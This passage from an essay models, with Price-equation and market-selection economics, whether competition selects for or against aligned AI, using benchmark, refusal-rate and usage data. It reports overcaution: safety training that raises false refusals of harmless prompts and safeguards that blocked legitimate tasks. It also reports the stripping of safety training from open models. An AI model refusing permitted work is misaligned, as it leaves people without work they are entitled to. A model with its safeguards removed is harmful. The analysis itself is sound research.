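If the safety gradient g_s conflicts with the reasoning gradient, the formula removes the part of g_s that works against reasoning. Otherwise, it leaves g_s unchanged. As a result, the safety part of the update can't harm reasoning when the steps are very small.

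The table gives average test scores before and after safety training. STAR-1 is an earlier method that Sun and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Model | Safety training | Score before | Score after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 | −49% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 | −11% |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 7B | STAR-1 | 65.5 | 61.5 | −6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 1.5B | SAVeR² | 45.9 | 47.4 | +3% |
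| DeepSeek-distilled, 7B | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 | −1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B (general knowledge only) | SAVeR² | 86.6 | 85.3 | −2% |

Sun and colleagues define the tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if performance rises. A population model needs the signed change, because a gain could make s negative, meaning that aligned agents have the advantage.

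The two gains in the table are weak evidence of a negative tax. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, and the smallest model's improvement on it is one extra correct answer. SAVeR² also includes reasoning training that the original models didn't get. The competitor that matters for s is a developer who spends the same effort on reasoning alone, and whose model might have gained more.

Other research also suggests that the tax depends on the method. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it as a loss of capability that is spread over the network, partly recoverable and sometimes negative. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) calls it a design choice and argues that wider networks, better data and different architectures can reduce or remove it. Part of the argument is that, in five model families, negative correlations between benchmark scores turn positive when the scores are divided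 by network width. This is weak evidence, because dividing two scores by the same number can itself make them correlate.

Accuracy tests also miss some drawbacks of alignment. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites evidence that alignment training makes models' outputs less varied and their confidence a less reliable guide to whether they are right. But the tests also leave out whatever customers would pay for a system they can trust.

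### Computing cost, delay and refused work

Safety training can take very little computation. Huang and colleagues needed at most 15 minutes on eight graphics processors. The computation needed to run the model matters more, because models trained with SAVeR² reason about safety before answering even harmless prompts. If this reasoning added 3% to the computation per answer, the same hardware would run about 3% fewer copies. This alignment tax would translate almost directly into a selection coefficient, even if no customer noticed a difference.

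The competitive effect of refusals is harder to estimate. Sun and colleagues' method raised false refusals from 4.7% to 22.3% on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Without extra training to reduce false refusals, the rate rose to 47.7%. These prompts are deliberately tricky, so the rate in ordinary use should be far lower. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, including some with harmless requests.

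Anthropic's next release provides an unusually clean measurement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks. Fable's score was 8% lower in relative terms, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

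Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gap alone would be only moderately strong evidence. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards intervened. The comparison covers external filters, not the model's own values, although customers can't choose one without the other.

The same benchmark gives a rough price for delay. Fable's score rose from 42.0% to 55.8% in the twelve weeks between versions 5 and 5.1, or just over one point per week. At that pace, the safeguards cost about as much as releasing the model a month late. (Some of the rise may have come from safeguards that intervened less often.)

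Developers may also give up a safety measure before they lose any customers over it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts how, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment that could have stopped a release. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the Price equation, any resulting change in later Claude models would count as transmission, even though fear of competition caused it.

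### From a benchmark loss to a selection coefficient

A model that scores 3% lower on a test doesn't necessarily leave 3% fewer copies. The lower score reduces the number of copies only if the model does customers' work less well, customers use it less as a result, revenue falls, and the developer then devotes less computing power to the model and its successors.

A model's average score can also be a poor measure of how well it does a particular customer's work. SAVeR² lowered the 7B model's average by 1%, but the model's general knowledge score rose by 4% and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by 15%. That fall would be a serious loss to a customer who wanted the model for programming.

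Each later link has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the one before. If r is the aligned system's task success relative to its rival's, and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the elasticities of relative use, revenue and computing power, then

s = 1 − r^(e₁e₂e₃)

Suppose an aligned system succeeds at 3% fewer tasks, so that r = 0.97. In the first market below, customers have long contracts and differing needs, and investors smooth out differences in revenue. In the second, customers send nearly all their work to whichever system is slightly better, and investors favour the leader. All the elasticities are assumed.

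| | Varied market | Winner-take-most market |
|---|---|---|
| Use per 1% of task success | 0.5% | 15% |
| Revenue per 1% of use | 1% | 1% |
| Computing power per 1% of revenue | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Combined elasticity | 0.4 | 18 |
| Selection coefficient s | 0.012 | 0.42 |

Starting from 99%, the aligned share would take 377 generations to fall to half in the first market and about eight in the second.

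The example also assumes that the loss repeats every generation, but it may not. If customers choose again from scratch each generation and the quality gap stays the same, the aligned system loses customers once and then keeps a steady share. In the winner-take-most market, an aligned system that started with half the customers would drop to 37% and stay there. If each generation's growth instead builds on the previous generation's share, for example because new customers copy existing ones, the aligned system's share would fall to 6% after five generations. Only a loss that repeats this way is a selection coefficient in the replicator equation.

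A developer can also offset lower quality with a lower price, so that it loses revenue instead of usage. Prices change by much more than 3%. For example, Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 than for Fable 5.1 two months earlier.

Real elasticities are hard to establish. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a decline in its models' quality relative to competitors'. But he also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, and one quarter of data isn't enough to separate these causes.

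### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, a very large customer, directly penalised Anthropic for restricting the use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

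The talks failed, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This gave OpenAI, Google and xAI a chance to take over Anthropic's government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*.

Anthropic sued in March 2026, and its executives told the court what they expected to lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their figures:

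- more than $150 million a year in Defense Department contracts, immediately
- 50% to 100% of revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the department
- "multiple billions of dollars" of total revenue in 2026

Among defence contractors, that would mean an s of between 0.5 and 1, far more than any benchmark loss would suggest. For the company as a whole, s would be much smaller. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so the $150 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue at that rate. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, that would be about a tenth of revenue in the second and third quarters combined, and a smaller share of the whole year's.

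The company made these projections in a lawsuit, where it had good reason to emphasize the damage. The penalty could still have done damage even though revenue grew by 45% between the second and third quarters, because s depends only on growth relative to competitors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in that quarter compared with OpenAI.

A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August over the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, but in September an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges observed Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, so refused work was part of the dispute. But much of the projected loss involved customers outside defence. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract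 because of the "situation" with the Pentagon.

The case is poor evidence that customers in general dislike aligned models, because the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, and the rivals that stood to gain also train their models to refuse harmful requests. It does show that a powerful customer can impose a penalty unrelated to how well a model works, and that the penalty can affect every copy of the model at once. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that customers may delay or forgo purchases however the litigation ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

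### Penalties for a lack of restrictions

Restrictions can also increase the number of customers a model reaches. Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from the public in April 2026, partly because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company can offer Fable to everyone because of the model's safeguards. Only vetted organisations can get direct access to Mythos.

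Fable 5.1's tax relative to Mythos is 8% on Terminal-Bench, but its potential market is much larger, so s is probably negative even though the tax is positive. This advantage comes from Anthropic's decision about whom to sell to, so a competitor could remove it by selling an unrestricted model to everyone. A regulator could make the advantage last by barring such sales.

Customers sometimes object more to a company hiding a restriction than to the restriction itself. In June 2026, AI researchers discovered that Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about developing advanced AI. Anthropic apologised and made the downgrades visible but kept them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some critics opposed the restriction itself, so the change resolved only some of the complaints.

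Limits on insurance give developers another reason to avoid dangerous systems. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The losses could then put the developer that caused it out of business. If restrictions reduced the yearly chance of this from 2% to 1%, the restricted lineage would gain an advantage of about 1% a year. With one-year generations, that would almost cancel the s of 0.012 in the varied market. But measuring s in a year without an incident would miss this advantage. Lo and Zhao likewise treat alignment as a disadvantage in normal times that human help after failures can offset.

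### The sign and range of s

The evidence doesn't settle whether s is positive or negative. Careful safety training changes average test scores by at most about 3% in either direction. Refused work could add a loss of up to 5% if every session with a flagged request were worthless to the customer. If the combined elasticity is one and the losses repeat each generation, s would lie between about −0.03 and 0.08, a range that includes the 0.05 used in the earlier examples.

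The same differences have much larger effects in a winner-take-most market with a combined elasticity of 18. An 8% loss gives an s of 0.78, while a 3% gain lets aligned systems grow 70% more per generation than their rivals. The structure of the market therefore matters more than the exact size of the alignment tax, and small improvements in training could determine whether aligned systems outcompete their rivals.

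These estimates apply to the alignment that developers now sell, which is mostly refusing harmful requests. They don't apply to agents that give up a substantial part of their resources to help people. For those agents, s is roughly the fraction they give up, no matter how well they are trained, unless people give back an equivalent amount.

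## Can selection be measured in real AI markets and model collections?

The last section's range for s, from −0.03 to 0.08, depends on an assumed link between how well a model works and how fast it spreads. Records of which models people use could replace that assumption. Researchers have used such records to measure how strongly capability affects a model's spread in one market, but measuring the effect of a value is much harder.

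### Estimating s from shares

A constant fitness difference makes the log ratio of two types' shares change at a steady rate, so one can estimate s by fitting a straight line to that log ratio over time. If the line for aligned against unaligned agents has slope b per generation, then s = 1 − e^b. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* uses this method for two strains of bacteria living in fly cells, and *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses a continuous-time version for cancer cells.

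*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) provides data for an example. It covers weekly downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and records whether each popular model's developer had disclosed the training data and made it available. Disclosure isn't a value that a model holds, but selection on a value would be calculated the same way.

| Period | Share of downloads with available training data | Log odds |
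|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 79.3% | 1.34 |
| 2023 | 58.5% | 0.34 |
| 2024 | 53.5% | 0.14 |
| 2025, to August | 39.8% | −0.41 |

The best-fit line falls by 0.47 a year when each figure is placed at the middle of its period. The 95% range is wide, from 0.25 to 0.69, because there are only four points. If a generation lasts six months, the selection coefficient (s) against disclosure is 0.21, with a range of 0.12 to 0.29.

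That range covers only the scatter around the line, and what produced the slope is a bigger uncertainty. In the terms of the Price equation, the slope combines selection among existing models, differences between parents and successors, and the arrival of newcomers. The mix of downloads also changed, with text encoders, which index or classify text instead of writing it, falling from 76.8% before late 2022 to 32.8% by 2025. If encoders usually came with available training data, this shift could have reduced disclosure even if no user cared about disclosure.

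The same problem can make selection seem to favour alignment. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common alignment method, made up 0.1% of downloads up to 2022 and 4.1% in 2025. But the share of downloads for the architecture behind most chatbots also rose, from 8.1% to 20.8%, and developers mainly use the method for chatbots.

### Separating a value from capability

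Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, handled traits that occur together by regressing each individual's relative fitness on all the measured traits at once. With capability and a value score as the traits, the regression is the fitness equation from the hitchhiking example, except that the selection gradients β_c (for capability) and β_v (for the value) are now estimated from data.

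*Selection on multiple characters* (Holsinger, 2017) goes through one of Lande and Arnold's examples, in which 39 of 94 bugs collected after a storm on Lake Michigan were still alive. Selection slightly reduced average thorax size, by 0.06 standard deviations. But in the regression, thorax size had a gradient of +0.58 (standard error 0.19), so a larger thorax helped bugs that were otherwise the same size. Average thorax size still fell because large wings were a serious disadvantage (a gradient of −0.74) and usually came with a large thorax (a correlation of 0.71). The product of those two figures, −0.53, cancels most of the benefit of a larger thorax. A value could likewise attract customers and still become rarer because it is most common in weaker models.

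This regression doesn't require knowing how traits are inherited. Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, considers this separation of selection from inheritance part of the method's legacy. A market study could therefore estimate β_v before anyone knows how faithfully retraining preserves the value.

However, the results depend heavily on which traits the regression includes. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* gives the example of leg length, which helps determine whether an animal escapes predators by affecting its running speed. If the regression includes speed, leg length can appear to have no effect even though it matters. The same problem arises with capability if safety training lowers test scores and the lower scores drive customers away. A regression that includes capability then measures only how customers respond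 to the value itself, and misses the alignment tax. Leaving capability out includes the tax, but also any accidental association between the value and capability.

### Usage on a routing service

OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every major developer, and its customers can switch models by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the model versions sold there week by week from February 2024 to October 2026. After its launch period, a typical frontier version lost half of its share of revenue within twelve weeks, and the logarithm of its share fell by 0.070 a week. A disadvantage of s = 0.05 per six-month generation would lower that logarithm by only 0.002 a week, which would be hard to detect amid the normal turnover of models.

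Zhang and colleagues also ran a regression resembling Lande and Arnold's. It relates the logarithm of a version's share of use to its capability, price and other features, adjusting for developer and week. The table shows some of the results as multiples of a version's share, with 95% ranges based on the standard errors.

| Difference between two versions | Effect on share | Range |
|---|---|---|
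| One standard deviation more capable | × 15 | 7.5 to 32 |
| Twice the price | × 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| Open weights rather than closed | × 1.7 | 0.75 to 3.9 |

The regression includes no measure of values, but the last row suggests how precisely it could estimate the effect of a yes-or-no value such as "refuses harmful requests". The 11,004 weekly observations come from only 261 versions, and the effect of open weights is uncertain by a factor of five. At that precision, a trait would have to roughly triple a version's share, or cut it to a third, for a study to detect the effect reliably. Detecting a 5% difference would take about 140,000 versions.

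Adjusting for developers would remove most of the effect of a value from the estimate, because safety policies differ mostly between companies. Without the adjustment, the estimate would also include the effects of the company's brand and sales force.

These results also describe how large a version's share is, not how fast it grows. By Zhang and colleagues' estimate, an alignment tax that kept a developer 0.1 standard deviations behind its rivals would cause a one-time 24% drop in its share relative to theirs. With six-month generations, s would be 0.24 only if the developer fell another 0.1 standard deviations behind every six months.

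The strength of selection depends on what people use the models for. A frontier version's share of programming use fell by 0.081 log points a week, compared with 0.024 for role-play and no measurable decline for translation. A value that reduced capability would therefore probably be selected against more strongly in coding agents than in translators.

The results also depend on whether one tracks versions or lineages. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter. Anthropic then released a successor, and within four weeks the older version had only a quarter of its former share. Someone tracking versions would see a collapse, even though some of those customers had moved to the next Claude. Zhang and colleagues attribute, on average, about four fifths of a frontier version's losses to newer rivals and between a tenth and a third to the developer's own newer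 models, depending on the demand model.

Measuring AI use in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, can give a different result from measuring it in dollars. *State of AI* (2026) found that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half the tokens processed by open models on OpenRouter in late 2024, but later no single model accounted for more than a quarter. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the market as a whole became more concentrated when use was weighted by dollars instead of tokens.

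OpenRouter doesn't cover companies' own chatbots or large negotiated contracts. Company revenue and user counts include these, but they combine all of a company's models into one figure, and there are only a few large companies to compare. A company's revenue can also grow quickly while it loses ground to a rival, as Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 suggests.

### Family trees and downloads on Hugging Face

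Hugging Face has far more models, and many of them list their parents. Laufer and colleagues used these records to measure how often traits change between a parent and a fine-tuned child. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 cases, and the model's main task changed in 23%. Most changes ran in a consistent direction, and 84% of licence changes fit a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to permissive. For example, the licence of Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires developers to pass on its terms, but when a child's licence was different, it was most often one without such rules. The child's documentation was also about half as long as the parent's.

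These figures describe the transmission term. They don't show whether models with permissive licences leave more descendants, although researchers could use the same family trees to find out. A licence also restricts a model's users rather than its behaviour.

The data most relevant to alignment are on models whose safety training someone has deliberately removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. New originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool made it much easier to remove safety training.

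That jump is an increase in the mutation rate rather than evidence of higher fitness. Fitness depends on whether these models leave more copies than similar models that kept their safety training. The 10a Labs count averages 2.4 repackaged copies per original, but there is no comparable figure for the models that kept it. Three accounts also made 52% of the copies, so the average depends heavily on a few uploaders.

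None of these studies estimates selection on an alignment-related trait. The essay *Darwin's LLMs*, by bturtel, argues that natural selection is already shaping AI, and notes that some models on Hugging Face have millions of downloads while others have none. Such large differences make strong selection possible, but they don't show which traits cause them.

### Other causes of success

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps downloading old models automatically, so for many of their analyses they counted only models less than a year old. Defaults also affect which models people use. Among applications built on models without safety training, 10a Labs found that 30% used a single model family, mainly because a popular registry offers it by default. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), OpenRouter's customers can also name a fallback model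 for specified circumstances, so a model's use can grow even if it is no one's first choice.

The effect of price is hard to separate from that of quality, because developers can charge more for better models and rarely change a price after release. Zhang and colleagues looked for price differences unrelated to quality and found none they could rely on, so their estimate of the effect of price may be too small.

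Model collections also contain fewer independent cases than models, because many models are fine-tuned from the same base. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned models. If each of those 52 families counts as one case, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.14 between a value and capability.

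The tests used to measure values keep changing. Eicher simulated an evaluator that replaces redundant questions with questions about beliefs the test had covered poorly. This improves the test, but scores from before and after the change aren't comparable. The published audits that EleutherAI uses to calibrate its model have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues solved a similar problem for capability with an item-response model, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, if enough of the tests overlap. Developers could do the same for values by asking each new model some of the old questions. But a single scale suits capability better than values, because a model can become more honest without becoming more obedient.

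### A study that could measure selection on a value

Biologists have often measured selection with too few individuals, a mistake that a sufficiently large study of AI systems would avoid. Hersch and Phillips (2004), in *Power and Potential Bias in Field Studies of Natural Selection*, reviewed 298 estimates of selection and found that most came from studies too small to reliably detect selection of the strength they reported. They recommend sampling at least several hundred individuals, and warn that published estimates will be too high if researchers publish small studies only when the results are significant.

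AI has too few independent families for a survey of that kind, so an experiment would work better. It should test a value that is safe to leave out, such as telling users when they are wrong instead of flattering them. The smallest convincing version might look like this:

1. Take base models from as many separate families as possible and fine-tune each one twice, with equal effort, once with the value and once without it.
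2. Give both versions the same fixed tests of capability and of the value.
3. Offer them on a routing service under neutral names, at the same price and speed, and assign each customer to one version at random.
4. Let customers leave for any other model, and count how many still use their assigned version a month later.

If 50% of customers stay with the version without the value in a given month and 47.5% stay with the version that has it, s is 0.05 per month. Random assignment balances customers' habits and needs, and fine-tuning both versions from the same parent removes most accidental correlation between the value and capability. As it should, s still includes the effect of any capability lost by training in the value.

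The size of the study depends on how much the effect varies between families. Suppose half the customers stay and the logarithm of the ratio between the two versions' retention rates has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs. An 80% chance of detecting an s of 0.05 would require about 40 pairs and 600 customers per version, or 48,000 customers in total. For an s of 0.2, eight pairs and 1,600 customers in total would be enough. Adding customers to a single pair would take fewer resources, but would measure selection only in that family.

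The experiment should run for at least two rounds. In the second round, each version's budget for finding new customers should be proportional to its use at the end of the first. If the gap in use widens by the same proportion again, the disadvantage compounds and s can be used in the replicator equation. Predicting the values of later models would also require measuring how well the value survives retraining, which a training-loop experiment can do.

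## What does the economics of market selection show?

Nobody has yet measured how strongly AI markets select on a value, but economists have studied market selection among firms and investors since 1950. The *market selection hypothesis* holds that competition drives out firms and traders that don't maximise profit, so the survivors behave as if they all maximised profit. If that were always true, any value that made an AI system even slightly less profitable would eventually disappear from a competitive market. Economists have proved the hypothesis under some conditions and found counterexamples under others.

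### From Alchian to Friedman

Textbook economics assumes that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms can't do this because nobody knows in advance which choice will turn out best. He thought economists could still make predictions if the market selected among whatever firms happened to do. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving the next day.

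Alchian claimed only that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits. Selection can therefore favor only the best of what firms actually try, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is slow.

Market selection can also work without any firm changing its behaviour. If wages rise and every employer keeps the same number of workers, firms that use less labour still have lower costs and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less. In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for all of that change. An AI market could likewise lose a value even if every developer truthfully reported that it had never given up that value for profit.

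Friedman (1953) made a much stronger claim, that economists could assume firms maximise profit without studying how they make decisions. Critics had objected that businesspeople don't calculate the way economic theory says they do. Friedman answered that this hardly mattered, because firms prosper when their behaviour happens to match profit maximisation and lose resources when it doesn't.

### Winter's objections

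A large part of economics now rested on a claim about how populations of firms change, and Friedman had not proved it. Sidney Winter tested it with simple models of an evolving industry in a doctoral thesis he finished in 1964. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned.

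One such assumption is inheritance. Friedman allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit or from "random chance". A firm with a profitable habit grows, and the habit becomes more common. But a firm that picks the right output by luck this year will probably miss it next year, so its growth doesn't make good decisions more common.

Winter and Richard Nelson pointed out that selection might also fail to remove firms that don't maximise profit, because the most profitable way to run a firm can change as the market changes. Tjalling Koopmans objected that if economists believe in profit maximisation because of selection, they should put selection into their models and see what results.

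In the basic model of *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002), firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If two owners are equally patient and one earns a consistently higher return by maximising profit, that owner drives the other out. So Friedman was right about who survives, at least in this case. But the market may never settle, because growing firms change prices, and the new prices change which firms grow. In some of the paper's examples, output cycles forever and the economy produces less than it could from the same inputs.

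The result is weaker still once firms can raise money from investors. Selection then acts on how investors choose firms, and investors with mistaken beliefs can keep an unprofitable firm going. Blume and Easley give examples in which those investors get richer. If an AI developer depends on outside funding, its models' values may likewise last for as long as its backers can keep funding it.

### How accurate traders take over

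The clearest theorems concern traders in financial markets. Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. In these markets, if traders are equally patient, only those with the most accurate beliefs survive.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows how this works with a two-trader example. In each period, either event A or event B happens. Traders can buy one asset that pays 1 if A happens and another that pays 1 if B happens. Both traders have logarithmic utility, so each consumes a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides the rest between the two assets in proportion to the probabilities they assign to A and B.

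Suppose A really has a probability of 0.7. Ana believes this, while Ben believes the probability is 0.5. They start with equal wealth and each reinvest 90% of it. The price of asset A is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 0.6. After one period, each trader's share of total wealth is

new share = old share × (probability the trader gave to what happened) ÷ (price of that asset)

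If A happens, Ana's share rises to 0.5 × 0.7/0.6, or 58%. If B happens, it falls to 0.5 × 0.3/0.4, or 37.5%. This is the replicator equation again. A trader's fitness is the probability they gave to the event that happened, and average fitness is that event's price.

Each A multiplies the ratio of Ana's wealth to Ben's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each B multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On average, the logarithm of the ratio therefore rises by

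0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082 per period

This quantity is the *relative entropy* of the true probabilities with respect to Ben's beliefs, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when his beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. At this rate, Ana typically goes from half of the wealth to 99% in about 56 periods. But luck matters a lot at first, and Ben still has a 35% chance of being richer than Ana after ten periods.

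Patience matters as well as accuracy. Blume and Easley combine the two in a *survival index*:

survival index = ln β − relative entropy

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight the trader gives the next period relative to this one. With logarithmic utility, it is also the fraction of wealth the trader reinvests. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes. The table applies this rule to three versions of the example, with a true probability of 0.7.

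| Ana | Ben | Who takes over | Price of A in the long run | Typical time from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.7, reinvests 90% | Believes 0.5, reinvests 90% | Ana | 0.7 | 56 periods |
| Believes 0.6, reinvests 90% | Believes 0.5, reinvests 90% | Ana | 0.6 | 76 periods |
| Believes 0.7, reinvests 85% | Believes 0.5, reinvests 95% | Ben | 0.5 | 159 periods |

In the middle row, the winner is wrong because nobody holds the correct belief and selection can't produce it. In the bottom row, Ben has worse beliefs but wins because he reinvests more.

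An aligned agent that gives some of its wealth to people resembles a trader who reinvests less. If Ana and Ben otherwise reinvested the same fraction, Ana could give away up to 7.9% of what she would have reinvested in every period and still keep up with him. Greater skill can therefore offset what an aligned agent gives away, but only while its rivals lack that skill. If Ben learned the true probability, Ana would fall behind if she kept giving anything away. But even among traders who update their beliefs correctly, those who start with fewer possibilities to consider learn faster, and Blume and Easley find that market selection favours them.

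The theorem also assumes that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. It still holds if they grow slowly enough, but may fail if they grow too fast. This is a serious restriction for AI, where the supply of computing power is growing quickly. Growth cancels out of the replicator equation when fitnesses are taken as given, but in these models it can change fitnesses by changing how people save and how much risk they take.

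### How mistakes survive

Real markets are *incomplete*, meaning that people can't trade claims on every event. Blume and Easley show that the hypothesis can fail in such markets. Suppose traders can buy only one asset. Ana and Ben then earn the same return whatever they believe, so Ana can't profit from being right. If Ben is too optimistic about the asset and therefore reinvests 92% of his wealth each period while Ana reinvests 90%, his share of their wealth grows from half to 99% in about 209 periods. Coury proves more generally that in incomplete markets, some beliefs that never approach the truth survive whatever the traders' discount factors.

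A similar problem applies to values. Customers may be unable to pay extra for an AI system that would behave well in a rare emergency, for example because nobody can write or enforce such a contract. A developer then earns nothing extra by providing one, so the value could disappear even if customers would gladly have paid for it.

Misjudging risk can also make traders richer. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, studied traders who misjudge how variable an asset's returns are but are too few to affect its price. Suppose a risky asset earns 5 percentage points a year more than a safe one, with a standard deviation of 20%. A fairly cautious trader (with a relative risk aversion of 3) who knows this puts 42% of their wealth into it. An equally cautious trader who thinks the variance is half as large puts in 83%. The well-informed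 trader's wealth grows 1.7 points a year faster than it would in the safe asset alone, and the mistaken trader's grows 2.8 points faster. The mistake helps because it offsets caution that keeps the well-informed trader from taking enough risk to maximize growth. A trader who underestimated the variance by more than a factor of five would take so much risk that their wealth would grow more slowly than the well-informed trader's.

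This advantage builds slowly. If both traders start with equal wealth and spend the same fraction of it, the mistaken one typically takes 67 years to accumulate two thirds of their combined wealth.

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield, 2006) shows that irrational traders can still move prices even as their share of wealth becomes negligible, partly because they may bet heavily on extreme events. The share of agents that are aligned is a limited measure of safety for a similar reason. If 99% of agents are aligned, the remaining 1% may still have much more than 1% of the influence over rare but important events.

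In a market with few firms, a firm can also survive by hurting its rivals. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this "spiteful" behaviour. Suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If each produces 4 units, each earns 16, and neither can earn more by changing its own output. If one raises its output to 5, its profit falls to 15, but its rival's falls to 12. Because selection depends on relative success, it favours the firm that raised its output, even though that firm gave up profit. With only a few large AI developers, some could likewise gain share through behaviour that leaves them all poorer.

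Selection can even make a market less accurate. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.5 and two equally rich traders believe it is 0.6 and 0.42. The price starts at 0.51. The second trader is slightly more accurate and eventually holds nearly all the wealth, which moves the price to 0.42. Massari argues in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that markets in standard selection models lose the benefit of biases that cancel out, because selection favors the most accurate trader. A market that settled on one AI model family, even the most accurate one, would lose the same benefit.

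### What happens to real firms

Whether a firm survives depends on demand for its products as well as its efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied American plants that made nearly uniform products, such as concrete, sugar and gasoline, which let them separate how much a plant produced from the price it charged. Survival depended on profitability, and differences in demand mattered more than differences in physical productivity.

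A less efficient plant can outcompete a more efficient one if it sells its output at a higher price. Suppose two plants use the same inputs. One makes 110 tonnes and sells them at $9 each, earning $990. The other makes only 100 tonnes but sells them at $10.50 each, perhaps because customers find it more reliable, and earns $1,050. Trust in an aligned AI system could similarly make up for lower benchmark scores. Researchers who measured only those scores would then wrongly predict the system's decline.

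Large differences in productivity also persist. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that, in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Such differences can persist even when selection is strong, because new plants and bad decisions can keep adding inefficient producers while competition removes others, as in the balance between selection and copying errors.

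Economists can measure the contribution of selection by splitting an industry's productivity growth into parts, much as the multilevel Price equation does. If firm i has a market share of qᵢ and a productivity of pᵢ, and P is the industry's average at the start, then for firms that stay in business the parts are

- within firms: Σqᵢ·Δpᵢ
- between firms: ΣΔqᵢ·(pᵢ − P)
- cross term: ΣΔqᵢ·Δpᵢ

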